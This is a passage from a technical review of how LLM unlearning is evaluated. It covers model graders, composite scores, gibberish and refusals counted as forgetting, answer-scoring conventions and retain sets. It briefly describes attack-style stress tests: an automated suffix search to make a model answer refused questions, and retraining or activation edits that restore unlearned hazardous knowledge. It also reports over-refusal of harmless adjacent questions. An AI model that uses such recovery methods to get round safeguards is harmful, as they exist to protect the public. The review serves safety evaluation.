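Rules based on meaning should handle paraphrases better. Fan and colleagues' entailment score, which counts replies that imply the right answer, would mark both Bergen sentences as remembered and the Oslo sentence and the refusal as forgotten. It needs a judging model and a reference that contains only the fact being tested. If the reference says that Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in English *to reach a global audience*, an accurate entailment model would count "She mainly writes in English" as forgotten, because that reply doesn't imply the reason. Testing instead whether the reference entails the reply would count that reply as remembered, but would also accept a vague one such as "She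 writes books."

A general language model with written instructions is a more flexible grader. It can ignore the extra clause, recognise a partial answer and judge fluency separately from content. The grader in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* found answers that word overlap had missed. It also gave higher similarity ratings to the most probable alternatives than to the less probable ones, as one would expect if it was judging meaning.

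The paper also shows how such grading can go wrong. Its instructions for Gemini 2.5 Flash set a similarity scale from 0 to 5, where 5 means success. The next line defines 5 as identical meaning, which is total failure for unlearning. A grader could reasonably follow either line. The paper reports higher similarity ratings for its own methods than for the others and treats this as a good result, although its earlier experiment treats high similarity as a sign of retained knowledge.

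The researchers support their claim that model graders agree with people by citing the paper that introduced MT-Bench, in which people and models judged chatbot replies. Agreement about which of two replies is more helpful doesn't show that a grader can detect whether a supposedly forgotten fact remains, especially in a field where the grader itself may get the answer wrong.

A small error rate matters most when unlearning has worked. If a share $p$ of the replies leak the fact, the grader catches a share $s$ of the leaks, and it wrongly flags a share $w$ of the clean replies, the reported rate is

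$$r = s\,p + w\,(1 - p)$$

If $s = 95\%$ of leaking replies and $w = 5\%$ of other replies are flagged, a model that leaks in 90% of its replies gets a reported rate $r$ of 86%, which is close enough. A model that leaks in 2% gets 6.8%, and nearly three quarters of its flagged replies are false alarms. People could label a sample of the unlearned model's replies to estimate $s$ and $w$, and the evaluator could then recover the true rate as $p = (r - w)/(s - w)$. Labels on the base model's replies won't work, because those replies are easier to judge.

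Using several graders doesn't remove this problem if one vote is enough to count a response as actionable, as it was for Lee and colleagues. If each of their three graders wrongly flagged 5% of harmless responses, independently of the others, 14.3% of harmless responses would get at least one flag, about the same as the 13.8% they report for RMU. Requiring two flags would lower the false alarm rate to 0.7%. The real error rates could be much smaller, and the graders probably make some of the same mistakes, but readers can't check either from a table of results.

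### Composite scores

Since each rule fails differently, many papers combine several. *KUDA* (2026), for example, reports Forget Efficacy, which merges word overlap, probability, the truth ratio and other measures into one number. Dorna and colleagues selected four measures that did well when they tested them on models with known training data, and combined them with the harmonic mean:

$$\text{Mem} = \text{HM}\big(1 - \text{ES},\; 1 - \text{EM},\; 1 - P_{\text{para}},\; 1 - \text{TR}\big)$$

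EM is exact memorisation, $P_{\text{para}}$ is the probability of a paraphrased answer, and TR is their version of the truth ratio. A higher value means more forgetting. The harmonic mean stays close to the lowest of its inputs, so three good results can't make up for one bad one. Inputs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.30 and an ordinary average of 0.70.

On this scale, the model retrained without the forget set scored only 0.31, and the one unlearned with GradDiff scored 0.97. Ranking by this number alone would place GradDiff far ahead of a model that never saw the material. Dorna and colleagues call this over-unlearning, and their overall ranking also includes a privacy score that compares each model with the retrained one. Retrained models also have no fixed score on this scale. They scored between 0.53 and 0.58 in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, which uses the same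 four measures.

Lee and colleagues' score, SU-F1, combines safety and utility. If $W$ is accuracy on WMDP's biology questions and $X$ is accuracy on MMLU virology,

$$S = 1 - \frac{W}{W_{\text{base}}}, \qquad U = \frac{X}{X_{\text{base}}}, \qquad \text{SU-F1} = \frac{2SU}{S + U}$$

Their base model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 79.2% on WMDP. A model that knows none of the answers and guesses scores 25%, so its safety term is $1 - 25/79.2 \approx 0.68$. A model that refuses every question scores 0% and gets a safety term of 1, even if it has forgotten nothing.

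This limits how high real unlearning can score. A method that removed all the hazardous knowledge, so that the model could only guess, and did no damage to virology would get an SU-F1 of 0.81. Token Inoculation, which keeps the knowledge and teaches the model to refuse, scored 0.83.

Measuring the fall from the base score to chance instead of zero would fix the safety term. It wouldn't have changed the order of the top two methods on this model, Token Inoculation and RMU, because both already scored below chance on WMDP and Token Inoculation kept more of the base model's virology accuracy. Calculating back from the published averages gives about 90% kept for Token Inoculation and about 67% for RMU.

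The composite can also hide a difference in behavior that matters more than the score. On open-ended questions, ordinary refusal training got an SU-F1 of 0.760 and RMU got 0.759, but the refusal-trained model mostly refused, while the RMU model mostly gave wrong answers, some with actionable detail.

Yang and colleagues use a root mean square in their 2026 score, Statistic-Based Quality. It combines erasing quality $E$, itself a harmonic mean of four measures on the forget set, with retention quality $R$:

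$$\text{SBQ} = \sqrt{\frac{E^2 + R^2}{2}}$$

Squaring the forgetting and retention scores gives extra weight to the larger one. A model with perfect retention and no forgetting gets $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$, slightly more than a model with 0.7 on both. The harmonic mean would give the first model 0 and the second 0.7. An SBQ of 0.71 is therefore not enough to tell whether any unlearning has taken place.

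The same paper uses a second score that behaves quite differently. For a single measure $M$, such as extraction strength, the deviation score is

$$\text{DS} = 100\sqrt{M_{\text{forget}}^2 + (1 - M_{\text{retain}})^2}$$

and lower is better. This is the distance from an ideal model, whereas SBQ grows with the distance from the worst possible one. An untouched model with $M = 1$ on both sets gets a deviation score of 100, and a model with 0.3 on the forget set and 0.7 on the retain set gets 42. Here the balanced model wins easily. But the ideal assumes a forget score of zero, which for ROUGE-L is lower than a model that never learned the material would get.

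Yang and colleagues select models by the deviation score for extraction strength. They justify this choice by the score's strong correlation with SBQ, but part of that correlation is automatic because extraction strength is one of the four measures in $E$.

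## Gibberish and refusals counted as forgetting

A forget score falls whenever a model stops answering correctly, whatever it writes instead. At least four kinds of behaviour can cause this. The table illustrates them with the invented baker and an unrelated question.

| Outcome | "Where did Ida Holm open her first shop?" | "What is seven times eight?" |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Perhaps in Oslo. | 56 |
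| Refusal | I can't help with that. | 56 |
| Degenerate output on the topic | shop shop shop shop | 56 |
| General collapse | shop shop shop shop | shop shop shop shop |

Only the first row resembles a model that never learned the fact. A model that refuses may still contain the fact, and so may one that produces degenerate output, meaning repetitive or meaningless text that is neither an answer nor a refusal. In a general collapse, the model can no longer answer anything, and the low forget score is a by-product. The standard WMDP procedure can't distinguish these four cases because it compares only the logits of the four answer letters, not the text the model would write.

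In an example from Fan and colleagues, two versions of Llama-3 8B Instruct, one unlearned with NPO and the other with RMU, answered a WMDP question about synthesising viral genomes. Both chose D instead of the correct answer, B, which would count as two successes in a results table. When the models had to write their answers, the NPO model repeated "@nate" over and over, and the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone".

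The choice of D means something different for NPO than for RMU. NPO left the logits of all four letters nearly equal and far below those of some meaningless tokens. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so if the best letter is 15 below the top token, the top token is $e^{15}$, or about three million, times as probable. The model would therefore almost never write any of the four letters, and D probably beat the other three by a tiny margin. RMU only reordered the letters' logits, so its D was at least clearly ahead of the other letters. Fan and colleagues call NPO's behaviour over-forgetting, but, as in the toy model of letter choice, the letters' logits can become nearly equal without the model losing any facts.

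### Why the methods fail in different ways

Gradient ascent tends to make the whole model collapse. Most words in a hazardous document are ordinary, so making the document ever less likely also makes ordinary English less likely. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, a model trained this way answered "always always always" to questions from the forget set, the retain set, and sets about real authors and world facts. Its probability, ROUGE-L and truth ratio on the forget set were all zero, which would look like perfect forgetting.

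Adding a retain loss helps prevent a general collapse in the model's abilities, but not reliably. An informal study posted on a forum in 2026 tested six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The version trained with GradDiff, which has a retain loss, scored 26.4% on WMDP biology and 24.9% on MMLU, about chance on both. After some training on school mathematics, those scores rose to 54.1% and 54.7%, so the low WMDP score had been largely a symptom of the collapse.

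Doshi and Stickland measured the damage with perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a given text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1 \dots w_{t-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. On ordinary web text, Zephyr-7B's perplexity was 7.9 before unlearning and 8.5 after RMU on WMDP. After LLMU, which relies on gradient ascent, it was about 30,300. Zephyr's vocabulary has roughly 32,000 tokens, so the model predicted web text hardly better than if it had assigned every token the same probability. Yet the researchers had selected models that scored above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench, and a model that could write only nonsense would not have reached that MT-Bench score. Perplexity averages logarithms, so a small share of tokens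 to which the model assigns almost no probability can dominate the result, and it's better to examine the text the model writes.

NPO is less aggressive but has a related weakness, because its loss penalizes certain text without specifying what the model should write instead. With light training, the most likely replacement may be a paraphrase of the same fact, as in the TOFU examples of spurious unlearning. With heavier training, the paraphrases also become improbable, and the model may write gibberish. The damage can also spread beyond the topic. In the forum study, the NPO version wrote incoherent text regardless of the prompt, although it still scored 54.6% on MMLU.

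RMU tends to produce gibberish on the target topic, probably because it pushes activations in a random direction and the later layers have to work with the result. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) supports this explanation. When its method pushed activations towards a direction that represented a meaningful concept, the models often answered WMDP questions more coherently and grammatically than with a random direction, but their answers to MMLU questions got worse. However, Lee and colleagues' RMU model mostly wrote wrong answers rather than gibberish, and some of those answers contained hazardous detail.

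A single word may be enough to trigger the nonsense. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) unlearned the Challenger space shuttle disaster from a Llama model, then asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L, but after RMU it wrote "Answer Answer Answer". The word had appeared only in the forget set of the experiment's training data.

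Refusal training gives the model something definite to write, so its output is usually readable. But a model can learn a refusal badly. *Unlearning That Lasts* describes JensUn, a method that trains the model to reply "No idea". In an example from Peleg and colleagues, a JensUn model that had to forget events in a singer's life began its reply with "No", the first word of the refusal, but went on to name the rock band No Doubt. It wrote "doubt's lead singer, Gwen Stefani" and then started to repeat the phrase.

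Refusals can also spread to harmless questions. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested JensUn on 4,000 prompts about subjects close to the forgotten ones. The model refused 3.4% of them and repeated fragments of a refusal on another 0.8%. The combined rate ranged from 0.5% for questions on space missions to 9.0% for questions related to the Cod Wars, a fishing dispute between Britain and Iceland. In the forum study, refusal training instead reduced refusals of harmful requests. The original Llama model refused 98% of a standard set of these requests, but a version trained to say that it didn't know the answers to forget-set questions refused none.

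None of these four methods trains directly for the first row of the table. Fluent wrong answers do occur, but they can themselves cause harm. When asked about a well-known incident in the singer's life, the models unlearned with GradDiff and NPO made up scandals about her.

### Is gibberish a good result?

In 2024, Li and colleagues treated gibberish as evidence that their unlearning method, CUT, resisted attack. They took one biology and one cyber question from WMDP, reworded each until Yi-34B refused it, and ran an automated search for extra text that would make the model answer. The search succeeded on the base model in fewer than 50 steps. After unlearning with CUT, the model still wrote gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computation, which they call "a signal towards the resilience" of their method.

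Admittedly, the person running the search would have learned nothing. *BLADE* (2026) proposes a method that sometimes produces non-linguistic output, and defends this on similar grounds. It argues that obvious nonsense can't mislead people the way a plausible wrong answer about hazardous or private matters can, and that the method's output on the retain set remains coherent. On this view, the RMU model that wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone" was safer than one that invents a laboratory procedure.

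Peleg and colleagues disagree, arguing that methods which only suppress knowledge give the developer no control over what replaces it, and that the resulting mix of gibberish and harmful fabrications is ethically and legally unacceptable. They would rather the model refuse. Refusing also helps legitimate users, because a student who asks about viruses can at least tell that the model is declining to answer.

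The evidence is against treating gibberish as a sign that knowledge has been removed from the weights. In Li and colleagues' comparison, Zephyr-7B scored 1.00 on MT-Bench after unlearning with LLMU, the lowest possible grade, so it could no longer hold a conversation. It still chose the right letter on 59.5% of the biology questions, compared with 65.5% before unlearning. Doshi and Stickland trained their unlearned models on ordinary web text, which should contain few of the answers. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B had scored 14.6% on biology when it had to write a letter, and after this training it scored 65.7%, almost the same as the original model's 66.3%. Compared with these results, a failed search on two questions is weak evidence of resilience.

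*BLADE* trains the model to be as uncertain as possible on the forget set. It presents the resulting gibberish as not only safe but also genuine uncertainty that signals absent knowledge. But somebody who has never heard of Ida Holm is uncertain between Bergen, Oslo and other towns, and would not consider a punctuation mark as an answer. A model that spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary has lost the ability to form an answer, which a model that only lacked the knowledge would keep.

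Another objection is that nonsense reveals which topics a developer targeted. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) applied RMU and NPO to four models and detected traces of the unlearning in their outputs. A malicious user could use such traces to identify the targeted topics. But a refusal also reveals the topic, and only a fluent wrong answer would hide it, so this is hardly a reason to prefer refusals.

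The paper on *BLADE* also suggests replacing the nonsense with a standard "I don't know" after the model produces it. That would be sensible for users, but evaluators need the raw text, because they would mistake degenerate output for refusal if they saw only the filtered replies.

### Scoring replies without an answer

Once a model has to write its answer, the evaluator must decide what to do with replies that contain no usable letter. Let $v$ be the share of replies with a usable letter and $c$ the share of those that are right. Three conventions are common:

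$$a_{\text{wrong}} = vc, \qquad a_{\text{chance}} = vc + \frac{1-v}{4}, \qquad a_{\text{excluded}} = c$$

Suppose 30% of the replies are usable and half of those are right. Accuracy is 15% if the evaluator counts the unusable replies as wrong, 32.5% if the evaluator gives each of them a quarter of a point, and 50% if the evaluator leaves them out. The first figure looks like very strong unlearning, the second like nearly complete unlearning, and the third like a modest effect.

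All three conventions appear in published work, including work on ordinary multiple-choice tests. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) counts completed replies without a valid letter as wrong. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) gives such replies a score of 0.25, as Jang and colleagues do for unlearned models, but also reports results with them counted as wrong and describes both choices as valid. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) excludes refusals and malformed replies from one of its measures and reports their number separately.

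Doshi and Stickland report accuracy both with responses that gave no answer letter counted as wrong and with those responses excluded. The other columns of this table can be calculated from these two figures. The figures are percentages for WMDP's biology questions.

| Llama-3-8B | Replies with a letter | Rest counted as wrong | Rest credited at chance | Rest excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After LLMU | 5.1 | 3.0 | 26.7 | 59.4 |
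| After RMU | 36.5 | 10.8 | 26.7 | 29.6 |

The ranking of the two methods depends entirely on the scoring convention. LLMU appears to have removed more knowledge under the first, the two tie under the second, and RMU appears to have removed much more under the third. For Zephyr-7B after LLMU, the convention also determines whether the model appears to have forgotten anything. It scored 18.5%, below chance, when missing answer letters were counted as wrong, but 68.9% on the questions it answered, slightly higher than the original model's 66.5%.

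Counting unanswered questions as wrong is reasonable if the aim is to describe what a user gets from one prompt. Crediting them at chance assumes that the model would have had to guess, which is what the test should find out. It also gives a model that never produces a letter 25%, the ideal score for unlearning. Excluding them assumes that they resemble the answered questions, which is doubtful after unlearning because a model may answer mainly the questions that look least hazardous. With exclusion, Llama's 59.4% after LLMU is also based on only about 64 questions, if the test used all 1,273.

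*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which compares models' survey answers with people's, handles this better. It excludes invalid replies but also reports the result with each one counted as a failure, because replies may not be missing at random. For unlearning, the opposite extreme matters as well, since the model might have known every answer it didn't give. Its accuracy if it had answered everything must lie between

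$$vc \quad \text{and} \quad vc + (1 - v)$$

In the example with 30% usable replies, that range runs from 15% to 85%. For Llama after LLMU, it runs from 3% to 98%, so the written answers are almost useless for judging how much the model knows. Letter logits can narrow the range. They did so for Jang and colleagues' RMU model, whose logits were no more accurate than guessing on the questions where it wrote no letter.

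### When the right letter comes back

Degenerate output also complicates experiments meant to show that knowledge survived unlearning. In the forum study, altering the unlearned models' activations to reverse part of the unlearning raised accuracy on WMDP biology from 28.0% to 53.9% for RMU and from 34.3% to 57.9% for a variant of it, compared with 73.2% for the original model. The study then checked whether the models' written answers to a sample of the questions supported the letters they chose.

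| Model and questions | Text supports the right answer | Text doesn't support it | Text is contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly right | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, right before and after | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| Variant, newly right | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| Variant, right before and after | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Only 40% to 47% of the newly right answers looked genuine. Discounting RMU's rise of 25.9 points accordingly would leave about 10 points. But more than a third of the answers that the RMU model had got right all along would fail the same standard. The original model's text was contradictory only about 7% of the time, so much of the incoherence seems to be damage from unlearning, and a damaged model may know an answer but be unable to explain it.

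The comparison group isn't ideal either, because a model that scores 28% gets most of its right answers by luck. The percentages are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 answers per group. With samples that small, the difference between 40% and 63% could be chance.

The NPO version is even harder to interpret. Its accuracy rose from 26.6% to 56.4% while its text remained incoherent, and the author doesn't count this as clear recovery. But a rise of about 30 points must come from some information about which options are right. Part of the rise may come from a renewed ability to use clues in the options. So the letter score may overstate how much knowledge has come back, while the written text may understate it.

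### Labelling the responses

An evaluator can avoid much of this confusion by labelling each response before calculating any score. The model should answer in its own words, without options and without a filter on its output. The order of the checks matters because a single response can fit several labels:

1. If the response contains the right answer anywhere, it is *right*, even if the answer follows a refusal or sits in the middle of nonsense.
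2. If it is mostly repetition or meaningless text, it is *degenerate*.
3. If it declines to answer, it is a *refusal*.
4. Anything else is *wrong or unsure*, with a separate mark for hazardous detail.

Existing grading instructions only partly separate forgetting from gibberish and refusals. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) has a language model score fluency, refusal, invented content and correctness separately. These scores are useful if they aren't added together, because the refusal scale gives only 2 or 3 points out of 10 to a relevant answer that doesn't refuse. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) uses a "Meaningful Score" that rates readability regardless of correctness. This score detects gibberish, but it doesn't distinguish clear refusals from ordinary answers because it gives those refusals a 9 or 10.

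Simpler tools, such as a list of typical refusal phrases and a count of repeated word sequences, can check the grader. The count can catch repetitive text that perplexity can miss, because after a few repetitions of "always", almost any language model will predict another one. People should still label a sample by hand, including some borderline cases.

The evaluator should also run the same procedure on the base model, and should use at least three sets of prompts: hazardous questions, harmless questions that share their vocabulary, and questions on unrelated subjects. If 70% of responses to the hazardous questions are degenerate and almost none of the others are, the damage is confined to the topic. If responses to the harmless questions with shared vocabulary are also degenerate, the model is probably reacting to words, as with "Challenger". If responses to all three sets are degenerate,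 the model has collapsed, and its forget score shouldn't count as evidence of unlearning.

A results table should give the accuracy and the share of responses with each label for each set of prompts. The shares of right answers and of wrong answers with hazardous detail describe what a user would receive. An estimate of what the model still knows should treat refusals and degenerate responses as missing data and give the range of accuracies they allow.

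## Measuring what the model lost besides the target

Unlearning can also remove harmless knowledge and general abilities. Researchers use retain data to prevent and measure this damage. In training, the retain set is text that enters the retain loss, and in testing it is a set of questions, usually MMLU. The two may have nothing in common.

A retain set far from the target can make a crude method look precise. Suppose a method teaches the model to write nonsense about anything biological. If the retain text consists of encyclopedia articles on all sorts of subjects, few of them are about biology, so the retain loss stays low. If the test questions are mostly about law, history and mathematics, accuracy stays high too, even though the model can no longer write sensibly about any part of biology.

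### The choice of Wikipedia

Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as retain text, although they had also collected text much closer to their targets. For biology, they sampled papers from across the field, leaving out those in the forget set and any that matched a list of hazardous topics. For cybersecurity, they gathered passages on subjects such as databases, operating systems and web development. They didn't train on either collection because CUT worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text. Similar text could reteach the model what it had just unlearned. They released both collections for others to try.

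The table gives percent accuracy on all of MMLU and on four of its subjects. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, reprints the RMU figures from the later version of the WMDP paper.

| Model | All of MMLU | Virology | Computer security | College biology | College computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B (first version) | 58.5 | 52.4 | 63.0 | 65.3 | 50.0 |
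| After CUT | 57.0 | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 | 47.0 |
| Zephyr-7B (later version) | 58.1 | 52.4 | 65.0 | 68.1 | 50.0 |
| After RMU | 57.1 | 25.9 | 45.0 | 63.2 | 49.0 |
| Yi-34B (first version) | 72.9 | 56.6 | 84.0 | 88.2 | 67.0 |
| After CUT | 69.0 | 27.7 | 46.0 | 81.9 | 52.0 |

Both methods reduced virology accuracy to about chance. On Yi-34B, accuracy in computer security fell by 38 points, more than twice the 16.6-point fall on WMDP's cyber questions. The two computing subjects have only 100 questions each, so a fall of three points could easily be noise, but a fall of 38 is too large for that. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CUT unlearns too much, and suggest that the retain sets they didn't use could make later methods more precise.

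The reason for choosing distant text applies only to training. Testing a model on harmless virology doesn't change its weights, so the test questions can be as close to the target as the developer wants. A developer who has to train on distant text has more reason to test on close questions, because nothing in the training protected the harmless knowledge near the target.

That reason also raises doubt about whether the model forgot the hazardous knowledge. If ordinary biology papers could bring back hazardous answers, either the papers contained those answers or the model had never lost them. One experiment in the paper might have helped decide between these explanations. After unlearning with CUT, further training on cybersecurity text restored the lost cyber score. The main text describes this training data as the harmless retain set, but a caption describes it as the forget set. If the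 main text is right, passages on databases and web development were enough to bring back answers about hacking.

Retain text on topics far from the target has remained common. Fan and colleagues used Wikipedia articles for their twelve methods, as did Doshi and Stickland for their WMDP experiments. Doshi and Stickland also tried to remove all of biology, using Wikipedia articles on history, physics and philosophy as the retain set. They measured utility on the MMLU subjects outside biology, which include those three, so the test partly covered topics that training had protected. Even so, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.6% after RMU and to 60.7% after LLMU. When the target was WMDP, RMU damaged the same model less than LLMU did, so a method that preserves utility well for one target may do worse for another.

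### What an average hides

The total score on MMLU is a weighted average. If subject $s$ has $n_s$ of the $N$ questions and accuracy on it falls by $\Delta_s$ points, the total falls by

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\,\Delta_s$$

Virology has 166 of about 14,000 questions. If accuracy there falls from 50% to 25%, so that the model does no better than guessing, the total falls by

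$$\frac{166}{14{,}000} \times 25 \approx 0.3 \text{ points.}$$

Three subjects of this size could collapse in the same way without lowering the total by a full point. Doshi and Stickland weight all subjects equally, which helps a little, but if one of the 57 subjects collapses, the total still falls by only 0.44 points.

The small fall in the total can also hide losses far from the target. With CUT, Zephyr-7B's total fell by 1.5 points, or about 210 questions if each question counts equally. Virology and computer security, the two subjects that the authors singled out, account for about 49 and 13 of these. More than two thirds of the net loss was therefore in other subjects (about half if subjects are weighted equally), though some of that may be noise.

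An average can also overstate the damage by including intended losses. When Li and colleagues used CUT to remove law from Zephyr-7B, the model's overall score fell from 58.6% to 50.8%, partly because it included the law questions, which the model was meant to fail.

Average accuracy can even rank two methods in the opposite order from accuracy on a single subject. Thaker and colleagues built a filter that recognises hazardous questions without changing the model's weights. They trained it on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and tested it on the other half. It matched RMU on WMDP's biology questions (31.7% against 31.2%). Its total MMLU accuracy was lower than RMU's (54.1% against 57.1%), but its virology accuracy was much higher (49.4% against 25.9%). A reader who looks only at the total would prefer RMU, even though the filter keeps more of the virology that medical students use.

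The filter also scored much higher in computer security, 66.0% against 45.0%, but this result is less impressive because it lowered accuracy on WMDP's cyber questions only from 44.0% to 39.8%. It had evidently let most of those questions through. Scores on harmless questions should be read alongside scores on the matching hazardous ones, because a method that removed nothing would also leave accuracy on the harmless questions unchanged.

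A results table should list the subjects closest to the target separately, for instance by giving the share of the base model's above-chance accuracy that remains after unlearning. After unlearning with CUT, Yi-34B kept 36% of its above-chance accuracy in computer security, compared with 92% on MMLU as a whole.

### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

MMLU also shares a weakness with WMDP. The software takes the model's answer from the logits for the four answer letters, so a model can score well and still be useless in conversation.

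The 2024 results for LLMU show how far MMLU and MT-Bench scores can diverge. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 58.5% to 45.2%, so it kept 60% of its lead over guessing, but its conversation grade on MT-Bench fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible. SSD, another of the older methods in the comparison, left the model with a lower MMLU score of 41.5% but a higher MT-Bench grade of 5.48, so judged by MMLU alone, the model that could still hold a conversation looks more damaged.

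The paper reports two different results for a third method, SCRUB. One table gives 53.7% on MMLU and a grade of 7.09, and a more detailed table gives 51.9% and 1.43. These are presumably two settings from the paper's search, unless one of the grades is a misprint. If they are two settings, one left a working chatbot and the other a broken one, even though their MMLU scores differed by less than two points.

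LLMU doesn't always have this effect. When Doshi and Stickland applied it to Llama-3-8B with the WMDP text, MMLU accuracy fell from 65.1% to 51.2% and the MT-Bench score from 8.07 to 5.17. Both final scores are just above the minimums of 50% and 5 that the researchers set when selecting models, so they reflect how much damage the researchers would accept as well as how much LLMU tends to do.

Fan and colleagues examine the gap more systematically in their comparison of twelve methods. For multiple-choice utility, they combine MMLU with MathQA (mathematical problems) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). For written utility, they use IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They report that NPO and RMU had similar multiple-choice utility but that NPO did much worse on the two written tests.

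"Similar" needs some qualification, because on MMLU alone NPO scored 46% and RMU 60%. If the two models did equally well on the other two tests, averaging would shrink this 14-point gap to less than five points. Doshi and Stickland measured about 65% for the same base model, so NPO had lost roughly half of the model's lead over guessing. The MMLU score alone showed serious damage, and averaging it with two other tests made that damage less visible.

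The written tests may be more sensitive because small errors accumulate. Suppose that an unlearned model has a 1% chance of going astray at each token. In a multiple-choice test this hardly matters, because the software compares the letters only once. If an arithmetic solution takes 150 tokens, the chance of getting through it is

$$0.99^{150} \approx 22\%$$

Real models can sometimes recover from a bad token, so this exaggerates the effect. But it shows how a model could keep most of its knowledge and still fail to write out a solution.

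DPO's MMLU accuracy was not clearly higher than that of NPO and similar methods, which had led earlier researchers to conclude that DPO preserved utility no better. On the written tests, IFEval and GSM8K, however, DPO scored close to the original model. The written tests were less favourable than MMLU to TAR, a variant of RMU, which did markedly worse on them than RMU itself.

NPO+IRM, one of the twelve methods, used GSM8K data during unlearning, and the researchers then used GSM8K to measure its utility. Its arithmetic score therefore partly reflects training that most of the other methods didn't get. IFEval, the other written test, avoids this problem. But neither test covers biology, so the study shows how well the models can write in general, not whether they can still write about virology.

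Lee and colleagues did test virology, by giving Qwen2.5-14B the 166 MMLU virology questions without answer options and having another language model mark the replies. The table gives percentages, and the last column can be calculated from the first.

| Qwen2.5-14B, virology | Right | Refused | Wrong | Right, as a share of the base model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34.3 | 0.0 | 65.7 | 100 |
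| RMU | 24.7 | 0.0 | 75.3 | 72 |
| NPO | 5.4 | 0.0 | 94.6 | 16 |
| Refusal training | 21.7 | 48.2 | 30.1 | 63 |
| Token Inoculation | 29.5 | 30.1 | 40.4 | 86 |

The NPO model answered only about nine questions correctly, compared with 57 for the base model. Even with one run per method, a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance. Token Inoculation, Lee and colleagues' own method, differs from RMU by only about eight questions, which could easily be chance.

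RMU did less harm here than it did to Zephyr-7B, whose virology score fell to chance. The models differ, but so did the way the settings were chosen. Lee and colleagues picked the version of each method with the best composite score, and the utility half of that score was accuracy on virology, so they in effect chose an RMU model that spared the subject. This suggests that some of the damage in 2024 was avoidable, and that developers might avoid it more often if their main utility score included a subject close to the target.

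As in the open-ended biology test, only Token Inoculation and the refusal model were trained to write answers. But the refusal model gave fewer right answers than RMU, so that training can't explain all the differences in scores.

Counting right answers also measures only part of what is lost when a model refuses. Token Inoculation refused about 50 of the questions but gave only eight fewer right answers than the base model, so most of the refusals must have replaced answers that would have been marked wrong. Some of those answers would have misled a student, so a refusal was an improvement. Others may have been useful without matching the answer key, and the score doesn't count their loss.

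Lee and colleagues measure the spread of refusals separately, with what they call refusal selectivity:

$$1 - \frac{\text{share of harmless questions refused}}{\text{share of hazardous questions refused}}$$

The measure is 0 if the model refuses hazardous and harmless questions equally often and 1 if it refuses only hazardous ones. On the open questions, Token Inoculation scores 0.66 and ordinary refusal training scores 0.49. RMU would score 1 even though it refused only 0.4% of the hazardous questions, because it refused none of the harmless ones. The measure is useful for comparing methods that refuse, but it should be reported with the refusal rates.

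### Small changes to harmless questions

So far, every question has been either hazardous or harmless. Thaker and colleagues argue that this separation is the problem. They looked at 72 papers on unlearning from 2024 and found that 82% used separate forget and retain questions. A method can succeed on such a test by sorting prompts into two kinds and treating each differently, but real prompts often contain some of both.

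The first experiment joined two TOFU questions into one prompt, the first about an author the model should have forgotten and the second about one it should have remembered. A model retrained without the forget set behaved as hoped, inventing an answer to the first question and answering the second correctly.

The unlearned models tended to treat the whole prompt as either forgotten material or harmless. In the printed example, a model trained with preference optimisation to decline questions about the forgotten authors refused both parts. ECO, the method from *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, uses a classifier to recognise prompts about forgotten material. The classifier missed this prompt, and the model answered both parts correctly. Across all the paired prompts, both methods more often erred by refusing both parts. Their scores on the harmless halves,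 measured by word overlap with the right answers, fell well below their scores on the same questions asked alone. Gradient ascent did worse than the other two methods on single questions, but pairing the questions hardly affected its scores.

When a model refuses a double question, it is a small nuisance if the user can ask the two parts separately, but it matters more if the user can't easily split the prompt. For example, someone who wants a summary of a long public health report has no convenient way to remove the two paragraphs about a dangerous pathogen.

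In the second experiment, Thaker and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the WMDP forget text. They left out questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the new option might have been a right answer. The correct option stayed the same, so a sensible test-taker should find the changed question slightly easier.

The base model's accuracy did generally rise. One can estimate by how much it should rise. Zephyr-7B's usual 58.1% corresponds to knowing about 44% of the answers and guessing on the rest. If it can always rule out the virus, it guesses among three options instead of four, and its accuracy becomes

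$$0.44 + \frac{0.56}{3} \approx 63\%$$

After RMU, accuracy fell by 28 points, to a little above chance. It fell by nearly 30 points in college biology, but by less in virology, where it was already close to chance before unlearning. After RMU+LAT, the model did worse than random guessing in every category tested.

The drop can't come from lost knowledge of law or history, because the same model answers the unchanged questions about as well as before. The name of the virus seems to disrupt the model's handling of the whole prompt. This is consistent with Pal and colleagues' finding that RMU worked almost as well on a list of keywords as on the full text. The forget score may partly reflect the same disruption, since nearly every WMDP biology question contains similar terms.

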